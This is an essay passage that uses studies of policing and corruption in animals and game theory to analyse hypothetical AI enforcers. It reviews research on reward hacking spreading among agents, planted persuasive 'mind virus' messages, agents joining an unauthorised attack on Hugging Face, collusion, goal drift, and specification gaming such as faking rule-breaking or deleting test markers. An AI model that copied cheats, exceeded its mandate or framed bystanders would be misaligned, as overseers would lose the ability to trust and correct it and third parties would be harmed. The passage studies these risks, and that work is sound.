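Some arrangements remove the reward for competing, which leaves less for police to do. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each member of a pair of chromosomes normally has an equal chance of getting into each one, so a chromosome can leave more copies only by helping the whole animal reproduce. Some chromosomes get into more than half of the eggs or sperm, an exception known as meiotic drive.

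Cells within a body could compete in much the same way. A mutant skin cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants, and if some of these could become eggs or sperm, the animal's offspring might inherit the mutation. Many animals, including insects and mammals, prevent this by setting aside their future reproductive cells early in development. After that, a skin cell's descendants die with the animal, however many there are. Leo Buss argued in 1987 that the success of multicellular animals depended on suppressing competition between cell lineages. Frank places this argument in the same tradition as the work on policing.

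Early separation helps because a mutation can reach the eggs or sperm by this route only if it arises before the separation. Suppose a selfish mutation occurs once in a million cell divisions. If the embryo sets its reproductive cells aside after a thousand divisions, about one embryo in a thousand will contain such a mutation by then. If it set them aside after a billion divisions, embryos would contain a thousand such mutations on average.

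The separation does not prevent cancer. Faster-dividing body cells still spread at the expense of their neighbours and can kill the animal, although its offspring don't inherit them. Some cancers also spread to other animals, such as one that Tasmanian devils pass to each other by biting.

### When police profit from their position

An honest police worker replaces another worker's egg with one of the queen's, while a selfish one replaces it with her own. The selfish worker's relatedness to the egg rises from 1/4 + 1/(2*n*) to 1, which is a gain for any number of mates, *n*. If we ignore other drawbacks, selfish policing therefore benefits a worker under a wider range of conditions than honest policing does.

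Bumblebee queens usually mate once, so a worker is more closely related to other workers' sons (0.75) than to the queen's (0.5), and kinship gives her no reason to defend the queen's monopoly. Yet in *Bombus terrestris*, queens and workers still eat eggs and attack one another late in the colony's life as they compete to control reproduction, and workers sometimes kill the queen, according to *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae*.

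Researchers have also documented corrupt policing in social wasps and ants. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012) point out in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* that in the wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, the police are mainly queens and workers that themselves cheat. They contrast this with a Japanese ant of the genus *Diacamma*, in which workers with inactive ovaries attack those with developed ones. So evolution seems able to produce both police that cheat and police that don't.

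In 2008, the biologists Omar Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson offered a general reason for cheats to police: a cheat exploits cooperators, so it benefits from driving out other cheats. The result is a division of labour in which cooperators leave the punishing to cheats. Pete Richerson, who studies the evolution of cooperation, compared the licence to cheat to payment for a service in Scientific American's *Why it Pays for Cheaters to Punish Other Cheaters*, and Eldakar likened the arrangement to a neighbourhood where the mafia keeps rival gangs out. Being allowed to cheat is valuable only while enough cooperators remain to exploit.

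In "Power and Corruption" (2011), Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán asked when such an arrangement could last. Individuals meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Some are also police, who punish any partner that cheats and lose *c* each time they do. An ordinary cheat loses *p* when punished, while a corrupt police officer loses *q*. The table shows what the individual in each row earns from meeting the one in each column. The payoffs, including *c* = 0.2, come from Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin's later simulations, but *p* = 5 and *q* = 3 are example values.

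| | Cooperator | Ordinary cheat | Honest police | Corrupt police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Ordinary cheat | 4 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Honest police | 2 | −1.2 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Corrupt police | 4 | −0.2 | 1 | −3.2 |

With these numbers, the population can settle at about 52 per cent cooperators and 48 per cent corrupt police, both earning 0.57 on average. Honest police would earn 0.48 in this population and ordinary cheats −0.29, so neither can get established. Everyone does better than in a population of ordinary cheats, where everyone earns 0, but much worse than in a population of cooperators, where everyone earns 2.

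Corrupt policing is stable only if

*p* > *q* + *c*,

which means that the police must enjoy a privilege large enough to cover the cost of punishing others. If corrupt police faced the same punishment of 5 as everyone else, then at the point where they and cooperators did equally well, both would earn 1.03 and an ordinary cheat would earn 1.10. Ordinary cheats could then invade, and the order that the corrupt police had maintained would break down. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán concluded that punishers should always face lighter punishment than others, and that economic policy might use corruption to society's advantage.

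A year later, Duéñez-Guzmán and the biologist Suzanne Sadedin nearly reversed this advice. They added a small transfer from cooperators to police, which could represent social status or a salary funded by taxes. In their simulations it was 0.01, a twentieth of the cost of punishing. Without cheats, honest police now earn slightly more than cooperators who don't police, so those free-riders no longer displace them. A population of honest police is then stable if both punishments exceed 2, the extra payoff from cheating a cooperator. The example above meets this condition, and honest police would earn 2 each instead of 0.57.

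Corrupt policing is also stable in that example, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. Populations that began with nearly everyone cooperating ended in general cheating or corruption, never in honest policing. When nearly everyone began as a corrupt police officer, up to 80 per cent of runs ended in honest policing, most often when punishments were harsh and equal. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin also cite evidence that corrupt human societies have less trust and lower wellbeing. That evidence can't prove their model right, but it counts against treating corruption as a useful way to fund the police.

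A group may need few police, and its powerful members are likely to take the role. Frank (1996) argued that small differences in vigour lead stronger individuals to do most of the policing, because it is relatively less of a burden for them. Krakauer, Page and Flack (2011), in *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems*, found a similar concentration among 48 mature pigtailed macaques in captivity. Only three specialised in policing, which here means breaking up fights without taking sides. All three were males, and the most powerful had 24 times the average social power of the other 45 monkeys. Observers recorded 104 interventions by him, and none provoked aggression against him. In the researchers' mathematical model, fights nearly disappear once the number of police passes a threshold, which does not rise with group size unless the group is very large.

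Krakauer and colleagues did not measure whether the three males took more food or matings in return, so the study is not evidence of corruption. It does show that the monkeys best able to stop fights were those that others were least able to punish. *Hypocrisy and Corruption*, a later game-theoretical study, assumes the same pattern in its model, where powerful individuals punish others more easily and escape punishment themselves. Punishment still maintains high levels of altruism in the model, but some punishers are less virtuous than others.

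### Which results require police that reproduce

Ratnieks's arithmetic and Frank's condition *r* < 1 − *c* explain how policing could arise by natural selection. Both require policing to be heritable and to affect how many copies of the relevant genes reach later generations. An AI enforcer polices because its developers build it to, so neither result is needed to explain its behavior. The high relatedness of identical copies also doesn't guarantee restraint. Relatedness matters in animals because helping a relative spreads shared genes, but a frozen enforcer that leaves no successors doesn't spread anything by helping its copies.

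The deep-sea fish comparison also depends on reproduction, but by the animals being policed, whether or not the police reproduce. Separating reproductive cells only addresses inheritance. An operator who kept all enforcers' records out of later training would block one inheritance route, but an enforcer could still seize machines during its own term, just as a tumour can grow within one body.

The corruption models don't require genetic inheritance, because their population dynamics also describe others imitating successful police. The incentive to cheat requires neither inheritance nor imitation. Suppose an enforcer surrounded by honest colleagues earns 2 by staying within its mandate or 4 by abusing it, with a penalty of 3 if they catch it. Abuse leaves it with 1 if they always catch it, but with an expected 2.5 if they catch it half the time, so it gains from abuse only in the second case.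 An enforcer that plans ahead or learns from its rewards could respond to this difference within a single deployment. Captured machines would count as a gain if they helped it clear the next outbreak faster, so it need not want wealth or descendants.

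## How bad conduct spreads among AI agents whose weights never change

An enforcer can also pick up conduct from what it reads. Language-model agents keep much of what they know about a job in text: the conversation so far, their notes, messages from colleagues, and files shared by the whole team. Identical enforcers with frozen weights could therefore behave differently in December than in January because the text they read has changed.

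*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the spread of bad conduct among agents as an epidemic. A "mutation" occurs when an agent commits a violation without having read about an earlier one. Contagion occurs when another agent reads about the violation and continues it, and recovery occurs when an agent notices what it is doing and stops. None of these steps requires the agents' weights to change. A violation that almost never starts by itself may still become common if agents readily copy it.

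### One wrong test

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that measured contagion in 20,111 agents, about 16,000 of them running on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each live session of a model counts as one agent, and in experiments with several rounds it counts once per round. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and the main analysis in writing before running them. The paper is a November 2026 preprint and has not yet passed peer review.

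Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which was wrong. If the right answer for some input was 12, the test might demand 13, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs, and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code and fail, or abort. A cheating agent made its code pass the wrong test, perhaps by adding a line that returned 13 for that one input. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

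Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted. Software labelled each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't, so honest work always appeared as a failure. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

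Once a teammate's cheat stood in the record as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in view, with 78 agents in each condition:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

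Agents may copy an accepted cheat because it seems permitted or because it shows them how to pass, and there is evidence for both. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, even though the agents saw the same code. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which permission alone does not easily explain. Vaid also looked for signs of permission in a small open model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Agents scored 0.49 on the probe's permission scale after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label, but the margins of error overlap, so this result adds little evidence.

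Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though that result is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. Other Claude models have copied cheats, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's models are safe in general. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they cheated, then gave their code to other models as reference material for new tasks. After ten examples of one type of cheat, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 85 per cent of its submissions and Claude Opus 5 in 17 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. In Vaid's experiments, the OpenAI models were the ones that cheated. A model's resistance seems to depend a good deal on the setting,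 so an agency would have to test its enforcers under conditions close to those of their real work.

### A reviewer that caught nearly every cheat

In the experiment closest to enforcement, an AI reviewer replaced the automatic labels. It read each submission and accepted or rejected it, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who then saw it cheated.

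The reviewer and the workers were the same model, gpt-5.6-luna. It recognised cheating in someone else's code almost every time, yet it cheated in about a third of cases when the task was its own. An agency that chose enforcers for their skill at spotting violations would therefore learn little about whether they would commit violations themselves.

The experiment leaves unclear how much of the cheating came from seeing the rejected code, because it had no comparison group of workers who saw no cheat. Elsewhere in the study, this model cheated at rates from 0 to 44 per cent without seeing an example, depending partly on whether the agents knew how acceptance worked. Since 34 per cent of the workers in this experiment cheated, exposure could explain almost all of the cheating if the true baseline was near zero, or none of it if the baseline was near 44 per cent. The experiments that changed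 only the label are better evidence that rejection fails to stop copying.

Vaid also measured only the workers' behavior and did not test how the reviewer would handle a task of its own after repeatedly reading cheats, which is the situation an enforcer would be in. Hu and colleagues likewise found that review by a separate agent reduced the number of cheats that got through, but their reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions too. Such false positives would make an enforcer dangerous to bystanders.

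### What survives a change of agent

Cheating carried over to new work in the same conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. With 168 agents in each group, chance could easily produce that 7-point gap.

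Notes are one way enforcers might inherit behavior and so evolve without reproducing, but this result suggests that ordinary notes carry bad habits poorly. It is also mildly encouraging for proposals to restore agents to a clean state. But notes written to spread conduct can do so. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a language model to breed messages that would persuade agents to adopt a cause and pass it on. They planted each message in one of six agents working on a shared coding project, and counted another agent as infected if its memory file came to advocate the cause. Some of these ideas survived when an agent's working context was wiped, because infected agents had written them into files that their successors read.

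A message promoting AI supremacy over humans infected Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Messages promoting harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread more widely. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Rogue systems would have a reason to leave such messages where enforcers would find them, and they could keep trying different wordings.

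### When copying sustains itself

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether one offender could corrupt a large organisation. Each agent worked on a single problem over several rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. On another problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule, so a planted cheater does not always lead others to cheat.

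Hu and colleagues worked out when a small number of hacks will grow. Suppose each agent reads *k* earlier submissions that passed the tests, and a small fraction *x* of these are hacks. The agent sees one with a probability of about *kx*. Let *θ* be the chance that an agent who has seen one hack submits another, and *u* the chance that an agent who has seen none solves the problem honestly. If agents never hack without an example, the fraction of hacks among the next passing submissions is about

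*x*′ = (*kθ*/*u*) × *x*.

Hacks spread if *kθ* is greater than *u*, and otherwise die out. For example, if *k* = 5 and *θ* = 0.1, then *kθ* is 0.5. On easy problems with *u* at 0.8, the fraction of hacks shrinks by more than a third each time. On hard problems with *u* at 0.25, the fraction doubles each time. The agents are equally corruptible in both cases, but on hard problems there is less honest work to dilute the hacks.

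Experiments by Hu and colleagues fit this pattern. The researchers passed code along chains of agents in which only the first had learned to cheat in training. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks, but on hard tasks several chains kept cheating after the first agent had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one type of hack became more common along the chain, and the agents' justifications for it became more persuasive.

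Warnings can curb the spread of cheating if they come early enough. In Vaid's networks, when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. In smaller teams with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But with the same warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated when the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat was unlabelled. Warnings worked when posted in the team chat, but made almost no difference when an honest agent left them in a note above its own code.

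### Two swarms

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw one arise on its own. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), a report for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, says they set 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The instructions told the agents not to cheat. The agents had properly proved 37 statements when one of them found a weakness in the checking system. The exploit spread over about 27 minutes, and agents used it to claim they had proved the remaining 34.

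Accepted proofs went into a shared library where others could study them. The first accepted proof closed a problem permanently, so an honest agent could lose its problem to a cheat at any moment. About 9 per cent of the agents exploited the weakness from the start, and another 5 per cent began honestly and then joined them. A further 24 per cent raised the alarm, so objectors outnumbered cheats among the agents that knew about the exploit. The other 62 per cent never noticed it. One objector stopped work until someone restored the integrity of the system. Another confirmed the flaw for itself, warned the others and filed a report.

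None of this stopped the cheating, because the objectors could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block another agent, and no human was reading the reports as they came in. An obvious remedy is to give such agents the power to act, which would make them enforcers. Some of the objectors already wanted the cheating agents to lose their credit. The study can't show how the objectors would have used such powers, and it covers only one case.

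The other swarm did damage outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of these joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, the model repository. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake, much as Vaid's agents had received a wrong test.

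*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, examined why the agents joined. An AI classifier sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave in their private reasoning. It found that 97 wanted information about the software that scored the test, 25 were following another agent's assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Some agents had several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the labels carefully.

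Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave two reasons for continuing: the task was impossible and "peers doing it". METR describes one agent that refused to take part, and METR's search found none that alerted a human. A few agents instead raised their concerns on the message board, which left the judgment to their fellow participants. This occasionally produced some restraint. When one agent asked whether it could email a researcher for access to data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it.

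The incident shows that hundreds of agents can join an effort they know is unauthorised, but it does not clearly show drift with fixed weights. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so training may have reinforced the habit. One internal model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent, also accounted for most of the activity, so the seven hundred agents' decisions to join were far from independent.

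### Drift in an agent's own history

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its own record. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a computing tool on mathematical problems. The tool was less efficient than unaided reasoning but made success on hard problems more likely. They then gave the model easy problems, where the tool was rarely worth using, and kept the results in its prompt. After five rounds, its tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57 to 17 per cent, and its accuracy from 59 to 45 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell less, from 59 to 47 per cent. This is closer to complacency than to misconduct, but an enforcer could go wrong in the same way. If officials had approved its last hundred requests for permission, it might conclude that asking was unnecessary.

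A second experiment put eight agents in a game where each chose whether to collude. If at least *t* of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent. If fewer did, each colluder lost 20 per cent. Agents who stayed out kept what they had. An agent can therefore expect to gain by colluding if it puts the chance that at least *t* − 1 of the other seven will collude above 50 per cent. If each of the seven colludes independently with the same probability, that probability must exceed 36 per cent for *t* = 4 and 64 per cent for *t* = 6.

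Han and colleagues had trained the agents not to collude, which cut the collusion rate at *t* = 4 from 77 per cent to as little as 36, right at the tipping point. Over three rounds in which the agents could see everyone's results, collusion rose again. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When *t* was 6 or 8, early failures discouraged the other agents, and collusion often fell almost to nothing. Whether the training held therefore depended on how many partners a violation needed. However, the models were small, and they were given the exact payoffs for collusion.

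An agent can inherit goal drift from the record of the agent it replaces. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio for profit while messages urged them to favour low emissions instead. Over 30 steps, drift, measured as the share of the budget in the wrong stocks, stayed at or near zero for every model except the older GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then had newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, and showed them its record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but a test of long tasks that starts with a clean record would miss this kind of failure in any model.

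In a harder version, many models correctly identified the goal and put new money into the right stocks, but never sold the wrong ones they had inherited. An enforcer that took over from an overreaching colleague might similarly stop seizing machines but keep those already seized.

### What carries over to enforcers

Enforcers would read about rogue conduct all day, but they would probably copy it selectively, because much of it would be useless to them. Vaid's agents copied code that solved the problem they were stuck on. An enforcer has no use for a rogue system's method of hiding from enforcers, but a method of entering a machine without its owner's consent might help an enforcer that is waiting for an official to authorise entry while the infection spreads. The methods most worth copying would be those that get around the limits on the enforcer's mandate.

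Other enforcers may be worse influences than the rogue systems. Suppose one enforcer seizes a whole data centre, and software closes the case because the infection has gone. The next enforcer to search the files finds a colleague's violation marked as a success. This closely resembles Vaid's accepted cheat. Cases where the permitted methods rarely work would be the most dangerous, since they leave few honest successes in the files. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For enforcers, this would mean checking how they cleared an infection before closing the case.

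We can learn little about enforcers from the percentages themselves. An enforcer's violations might be easier to excuse, because whether a seizure exceeds a mandate can be a matter of opinion, whereas whether code passes a wrong test is a matter of fact. But Vaid's cheats hurt nobody, and a model might be more reluctant to lock people out of their own building. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though it had a real victim, but nobody had chosen or trained those agents to police anything.

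## Choosing enforcers by the number of rogue systems they destroy

An agency that runs many enforcers has to decide which ones to copy, and the easiest thing to measure is how many rogue systems each has destroyed. The agency can learn little from this count about how an enforcer destroyed them. An enforcer that acts on weak evidence, or wrecks a hospital's server to remove a single infected program, may score as well as a careful one or better. Ruthlessness here means a readiness to harm bystanders in order to destroy a target. If ruthless enforcers tend to destroy more rogue systems, the agency will favour them without meaning to, as the operators in the data-centre example favoured loose ones.

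### How selection for one trait changes another

Animal breeders call this a correlated response. Dairy farmers who chose cows for milk yield also got less fertile cows, partly because some genes that raise yield lower fertility. A standard formula predicts the change in each generation:

*R<sub>Y</sub>* = *i* × *h<sub>X</sub>* × *h<sub>Y</sub>* × *r* × *σ<sub>Y</sub>*,

where

- *X* is the trait that the breeder selects, *Y* is another trait, and *R<sub>Y</sub>* is the change in the average of *Y*;
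- *i* is the selection intensity, or how far the chosen individuals exceed the average on *X*, in standard deviations;
- *h<sub>X</sub>* and *h<sub>Y</sub>* are the square roots of the traits' heritabilities, the shares of their variation that offspring can inherit;
- *r* is the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits;
- *σ<sub>Y</sub>* is the standard deviation of *Y*.

Suppose *X* is kills, *Y* is ruthlessness and *r* is 0.3, and the agency keeps the top 10 per cent of its enforcers by kills and replaces the rest with copies of them. If kills follow a normal distribution, the top tenth average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. If copying is also perfect, both values of *h* are 1, and average ruthlessness rises by 1.755 × 0.3, or 0.53 standard deviations. Four rounds raise it by 2.1 standard deviations, provided new variation restores the original spread and correlation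 each time.

An enforcer counts as dangerous here if its ruthlessness is more than two standard deviations above the original average. At the start, 2.3 per cent of enforcers are dangerous, rising to 7 per cent after one round and 54 per cent after four. This happens even though the correlation between kills and ruthlessness is only 0.3, which means kills account for 9 per cent of the variation in ruthlessness.

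The new variation could come from retraining, fresh instructions or accumulated notes. Without it, four rounds pick out the best one in 10,000 of the original enforcers, and ruthlessness rises by 1.2 standard deviations instead of 2.1. Luck also slows the process. If half the variation in kill counts comes from which cases the enforcers got, *h<sub>X</sub>* is 0.71 and the rise per round is 0.37. By the Price equation, selection has no effect on identical copies of a frozen model with identical instructions.

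Nobody has measured *r* for AI enforcers. It could be negative if reckless enforcers alert their targets, in which case selecting enforcers by the number of systems they destroy would make the population of enforcers gentler. A positive value seems more likely, because a careful enforcer spends time checking and leaves doubtful cases alone. If the agency also counts every destroyed system as rogue, false positives raise an enforcer's score.

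### Body counts and "false positives"

The US Army in Vietnam fought without a clear front line, and its commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead. The counts affected officers' evaluations and promotions, and some units rewarded high counts with leave. During Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen dead. The Army's inspector general later estimated that the operation might have caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

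In Colombia, soldiers murdered civilians to raise their count of enemies killed. They lured poor young men with offers of work, shot them, dressed them as guerrillas and reported them as killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives". In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal created under the 2016 peace agreement, reported at least 6,402 victims between 2002 and 2008. Commanders pressed their units for kills and rewarded them with leave, medals and promotion. A 2005 defence ministry directive set cash payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups.

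In 2007 the Colombian military began to rank demobilisations and captures above kills. The murders fell sharply after 2008, but by then the scandal was public and the government had dismissed senior officers, so it is unclear how much the new ranking contributed.

In both cases, soldiers mostly responded to incentives, since they could see what their superiors rewarded. Selection also played a part whenever an army promoted the officers with the highest counts. Either pressure could lead an enforcer to destroy a system of doubtful status and report it as rogue, or to plant rogue code on a harmless machine before destroying it, as Colombian soldiers planted weapons on the dead. An enforcer might also let an outbreak grow before acting. If ten rogue copies double every hour, an enforcer that waits three hours can destroy eighty instead of ten.

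### What training on a score does to language models

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. Each model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. The table gives results for a second method, which also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The gain is the trained model's share of wins against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged as deceptive.

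| Task and model | Gain (points) | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. This mostly fits a positive correlation between persuading people and deceiving them, but Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so the correlation can apparently change sign with the model and the task. The rates are also small. The paper's headline claim for sales pairs a 6.3 per cent gain with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised deception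 by 5.7 per cent.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), by Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, offers a closer parallel to a false kill. In one of its eight tests, a sales agent cannot reach its quota with valid sales, but can by logging a colleague's sale as its own. The paper compares four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. In every pair, the model with this training exploited the tests more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the models without this training sometimes made too little progress on a task to cheat.

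Telling models not to use a particular exploit nearly eliminated cheating in the sales test but had much less effect in the programming tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also knew which exploits to forbid, whereas an agency would not know all of them in advance.

Training on a flawed score may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with wrong tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. They then tested it in unrelated situations. In one, the model was a trading assistant and learned that its program would expand if one more human manager was caught breaking the rules, an offence it could fabricate. Scores on a combined measure of this and other misconduct rose as models learned to cheat, but did not rise in models that never learned to. The experiment independently replicated an earlier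 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

An enforcer that learned to frame harmless systems for credit might therefore become willing to frame people. The evidence comes from one model that had been told how to cheat, so it shows that this kind of spread is possible but not how often it would happen.

Jose and Stastny tested two ways to prevent it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case kept its misconduct close to that of models that never cheated, although it still cheated on the problems. Teaching it the same idea beforehand, through about 56,000 synthetic documents, raised misconduct scores from a range of 0.25 to 0.36 to a range of 0.37 to 0.55. When questioned, the models that had read the documents spoke favourably of cheating, as intended, so someone who only interviewed them would have wrongly concluded that the method had worked.

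### Searching faster for the wrong behaviour

AI systems can now generate and test changes to themselves, so an agency could improve its enforcers much faster this way than by copying the best ones. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens when the evaluator that judges the changes is wrong.

Each individual in their model chooses between two actions. Action *a* is right with probability *p*, and otherwise action *b* is right. Everyone faces the same situation, and those who choose wrongly leave no offspring. If they all chose *a*, the population would die out the first time *b* was right. It grows fastest when the fraction *f* that chooses *a* equals *p*. Any other value costs it, in logarithmic growth per generation,

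*R* = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)].

For enforcers, let *a* be destroying a suspicious program at once and *b* be waiting for an official. Say that *p* is 0.6 and that enforcers start at *f* = 0.4. In each round the system creates *n* variants, each of which moves *f* a random part of the way towards the evaluator's target. The system keeps the variant that gets closest and then learns a little more from the evaluator. Together, these steps multiply the remaining distance to the target by

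(1 − *λ*)(1 − *ρU*),

where *λ* is the fraction that learning removes, *ρ* is the largest fraction that a single variant can remove, and *U* is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. More variants make a large *U* more likely, so *f* reaches the target sooner.

Suppose the evaluator counts kills and its target is 0.8. Lo and Zhao prove that *f* approaches the wrong target as fast as it would have approached the right one, and that more variants only speed this up. With *λ* = 0.1, *ρ* = 0.5 and one variant per round, *f* averages 0.53 after one round, 0.62 after two and 0.74 after five. With ten variants, it averages 0.60 after one round and 0.79 after five. The first round with ten variants brings enforcers almost exactly to the best behaviour, but later rounds make their behaviour worse while their score keeps rising. At 0.8 the loss is 0.105, compared with 0.081 before the first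 round.

Real-world results can eventually correct the error if some enforcers stay at 0.6, because they outgrow the rest. Starting from one in 10,000, they need roughly 90 rounds to become half the population once the others have settled at 0.8. If the evaluator's target is 0.65, they need about 1,700 rounds because their growth advantage is much smaller. A slightly wrong evaluator could therefore mislead an agency for a very long time.

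The theorem follows fairly directly from the assumption that every variant moves towards the evaluator's target, so it is no evidence that real evaluators are wrong. It is useful for the rates it gives. Agencies would also be unlikely to delete every enforcer that made one bad call. But Lo and Zhao cite a real case of the problem in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code. One of its descendants got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on. An enforcer could do much the same by deleting evidence that its target was harmless.

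### Penalties for false positives

The agency could subtract *L* points for each false positive that it discovers. Let *d* be the chance that it discovers one. An enforcer that destroys a system it knows to be harmless gains a point with probability 1 − *d* and loses *L* points with probability *d*, so this pays on average unless

*L* > (1 − *d*)/*d*.

The penalty has to exceed 9 points if humans discover one false positive in ten, and 99 points if they discover one in a hundred. A penalty that large could also deter enforcers from acting on good evidence, since honest mistakes would be penalized as heavily as deliberate false positives.

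Penalties therefore require humans to find out that an enforcer has destroyed a harmless system. In Colombia, relatives of the dead helped to expose the murders. Owners will likewise report a missing payroll system, but there may be nobody to report the loss of a harmless AI agent that someone set running and forgot.

Even a penalty that humans always enforce can fail when the stakes are high. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study an agent that must choose between completing a task and keeping a rule. If it weighs the two with fixed weights, it breaks the rule with probability

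1 / [1 + exp(*θ<sub>C</sub>u<sub>C</sub>* − *θ<sub>T</sub>u<sub>T</sub>*)],

where *u<sub>T</sub>* is the value of completing the task, *u<sub>C</sub>* is the importance of the rule, and the *θ*s are the weights. In their numerical example the best weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. Take a rule of importance 2.5 that humans never want broken. The agent breaks it 0.5 per cent of the time when the task is worth 1, half the time when it is worth 3.4, and 97 per cent of the time when it is worth 5. A penalty that stops an enforcer from shutting down a hospital over a routine infection might not stop it when it believes that an outbreak threatens the whole country.

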